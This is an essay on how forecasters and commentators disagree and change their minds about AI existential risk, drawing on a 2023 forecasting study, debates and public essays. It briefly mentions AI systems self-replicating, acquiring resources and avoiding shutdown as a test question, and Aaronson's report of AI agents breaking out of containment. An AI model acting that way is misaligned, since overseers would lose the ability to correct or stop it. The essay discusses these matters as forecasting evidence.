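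The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
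| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Little of this change came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them (a sixth rise only corrected a typing error). Their median rose slightly,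 but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over the possible answers, the researchers expected learning the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

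This sounds like stubbornness, but some of it is arithmetic. People whose forecasts are consistent cannot expect to revise them upwards on average, or they should revise them now. If a sceptic who says 0.1% has a probability *q* of later saying 1% or more, then

*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so *q* ≤ 10%.

Even a completely open-minded sceptic should therefore expect to stay near 0.1%. The figure does show that the sceptics thought the most alarming tests were unlikely to give bad results, or that such results would probably not mean much.

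The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly every domain by 2100, and both saw a substantial risk of terrible outcomes over a thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, and it put more trust in long theoretical arguments. These are differences in priors and standards of evidence, and people on both sides could state them in plain English.

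### How well did they understand each other?

At the end of the study, everyone listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants attributed to sceptics arguments that the sceptics had made themselves: killing every human is hard, many separate things would have to go wrong, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

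That is plausible, but the test was easy. Participants had to give a few reasons, as in the British study of vegans and Brexit, and they could recall these after hearing them for two months. The researchers themselves compared the lists and did not ask participants whether the other side had described them correctly. Some participants complained, unprompted, that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

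The lists hint at what that level might involve. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Yael, wrote that for sceptics "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go wrong together. Yael thought *survival* looks conjunctive, because many things would have to go right. Someone who sees it this way has changed which outcome needs explaining, much as Newton did with motion, rather than added another reason for worry to the sceptic's list. None of the arguments that sceptics attributed to the concerned group captured this. Sceptics mentioned the argument that people should prepare for terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones, much more often than the concerned group did. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can accept that argument, so the sceptics may have been steelmanning.

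The forecasts are now three and a half years old, and some of the thinking behind them is out of date. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The institute has since reviewed what the forecasters got right, and *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) reports that the superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance by 2025. So assuming that the world changes slowly misled them about capabilities, though it may have helped them on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and that he graciously conceded this.

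### Rehearsing an opponent and writing with one

Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, tried something closer to an ideological Turing test. In 2024 he was preparing to debate the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the same subject in 2008. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts the probability of doom at about 50% and gives Hanson's figure as under 1%.

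Shapira prepared for the debate by arguing at length as Hanson, but admits in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that this "wasn't quite enough" to anticipate Hanson's answers. He usually begins a debate by absorbing the other person's position, and finds this easy because most people have only a few beliefs on the subject and have to improvise the rest. Hanson's beliefs were connected to many others, as one would expect of a framework. Nobody who shared Hanson's views judged the rehearsal, so the only evidence of how well it worked is Shapira's own report that it fell short. That report is fairly credible, since people seldom exaggerate such failures. The debate brought out some of the cruxes, but the two men still disagreed widely afterward.

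Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. That July, some of the writers from both sides had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from conversations with both sides. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor from "AI as Normal Technology" revised it until they were all satisfied.

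The five writers first had to define "strong AGI", because people had been using the term in different ways. They settled on AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything those humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Under this definition, the *AI 2027* writers agreed that AI would be a normal technology until roughly the point when strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their own framework would have failed or would no longer be useful. They had thus named in advance the kind of event that would put their framework into what MacIntyre called an epistemological crisis. All five also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

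Much of this resembles a trading zone. The two sides still understand AGI differently, but they share a definition that is good enough for listing policies, just as the radar physicists and engineers agreed on what came out of a component. Because both sides approved the text, it is better evidence than the lists in the 2023 study that their views are described accurately. But each side could have written the part about its own views, so the text doesn't show that Kapoor could write as Kokotajlo, or Kokotajlo as Kapoor.

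Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast reliable either. The Asterisk text says they all expected that AIs in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, an AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. I doubt that any of the writers meant to exclude mathematics, though someone could argue that it isn't a science.

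### People who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lacked a basic ability to learn on the job and so would not replace workers soon. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that by November he expected superintelligence by 2030.

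Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence AI could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that the model solved the problem without these abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. The companies mainly want to know which training recipe works, and a system that keeps testing well-defined ideas can help with that. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

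In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says it is "totally wrong" to think that a current system could automate all white-collar work. He kept his old argument but came to think it mattered less, because AI might speed up the research that would remove the weakness. This is roughly the continuity that MacIntyre asked for in a rational change of framework.

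Patel had been debating these questions for months, on and off his podcast, and wrote significant parts of the essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Self-persuasion could have contributed to his change of mind, but the evidence he cites is public, and readers can weigh it for themselves. The weakest step in his argument is from mathematics to AI research, since a computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas testing a new way of training a large model may take an expensive experiment. Patel changed his mind about *when* superintelligence will come, which is only one part of the first worldview, and a person can accept his dates and still expect superintelligence to go well.

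The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a similar change in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years ago he and many sceptical colleagues said people should start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. He says that both have now happened and that he has changed his view accordingly. He has no patience with people who deny having set such a threshold and then set a new one. Setting a threshold beforehand is the right kind of safeguard against drift, though Aaronson is reporting his from memory.

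The economist Noah Smith raised his estimate of AI risk without accepting the framework. Shapira's March 2026 listing for *Doom Debates* advertises an episode in which Smith explains why his probability of doom had risen tenfold. Eight months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) increasingly doubted that self-improvement was the right thing for people worried about AI safety to discuss.

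### People who know the case and disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil traced the disagreement to one premise, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AIs with a fixed supply of computing power and data keep finding more efficient ways to use it, and each improvement speeds up the next for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability.

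*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) opens with an accidental test of fluency. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him. A moment later Kokotajlo said that progress would probably accelerate a lot, "as Ege was describing". So he accepted his opponent's account of the mechanism but not the summary by Patel, who had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's view. One exchange proves little, but this one suggests that agreeing with people doesn't guarantee being able to speak for them.

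Erdil's forecast has moved too. Patel's April 2025 interview with him and a colleague was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, but his median for full automation is now 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a serious plan in either case. In odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, whereas the two medians at the start of the 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 300. This shows how much closer two informed opponents can be, though it doesn't measure convergence because the questions are different.

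The philosopher Williams is another informed sceptic. He divides the rival view into three claims, about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society, and presents the evidence for them sympathetically, including the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He doubts that change will be as fast or go as far as the view's holders expect, partly because extraordinary changes are rare. But he grants that he has no conclusive argument and that they are right about the direction of change. He comes close to principled disagreement, since he can say which claims he accepts and where his agreement ends.

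### Who is missing from these examples

These cases show that principled disagreement is possible and that people sometimes change their minds for reasons they can explain, but not which is more common among people who become fluent. Nobody tested Patel or Erdil on the opposing view before and after, and most of those who changed their minds cite events rather than anything they learned by thinking like an opponent. Opinion has shifted with the news in both directions. In 2023 the concerned group became less worried because governments had begun to pay attention, and in 2026 Patel and Aaronson were impressed by mathematics.

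The 2023 study also recruited people according to the forecasts they already made. Its sceptics had given extinction less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament, where they had heard arguments from experts paid to be persuasive. Any superforecaster persuaded by those arguments would not have qualified as a sceptic. The concerned participants were mostly recommended by people who worked on AI risk, and this method was unlikely to find anyone who had studied the subject and stopped worrying.

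Public changes of mind are an even more selective sample. Patel has a large audience and a striking new conclusion, both good reasons to publish an essay. Someone who spent 2024 studying Yudkowsky's arguments, found them unconvincing and went back to their old job probably didn't write about it.
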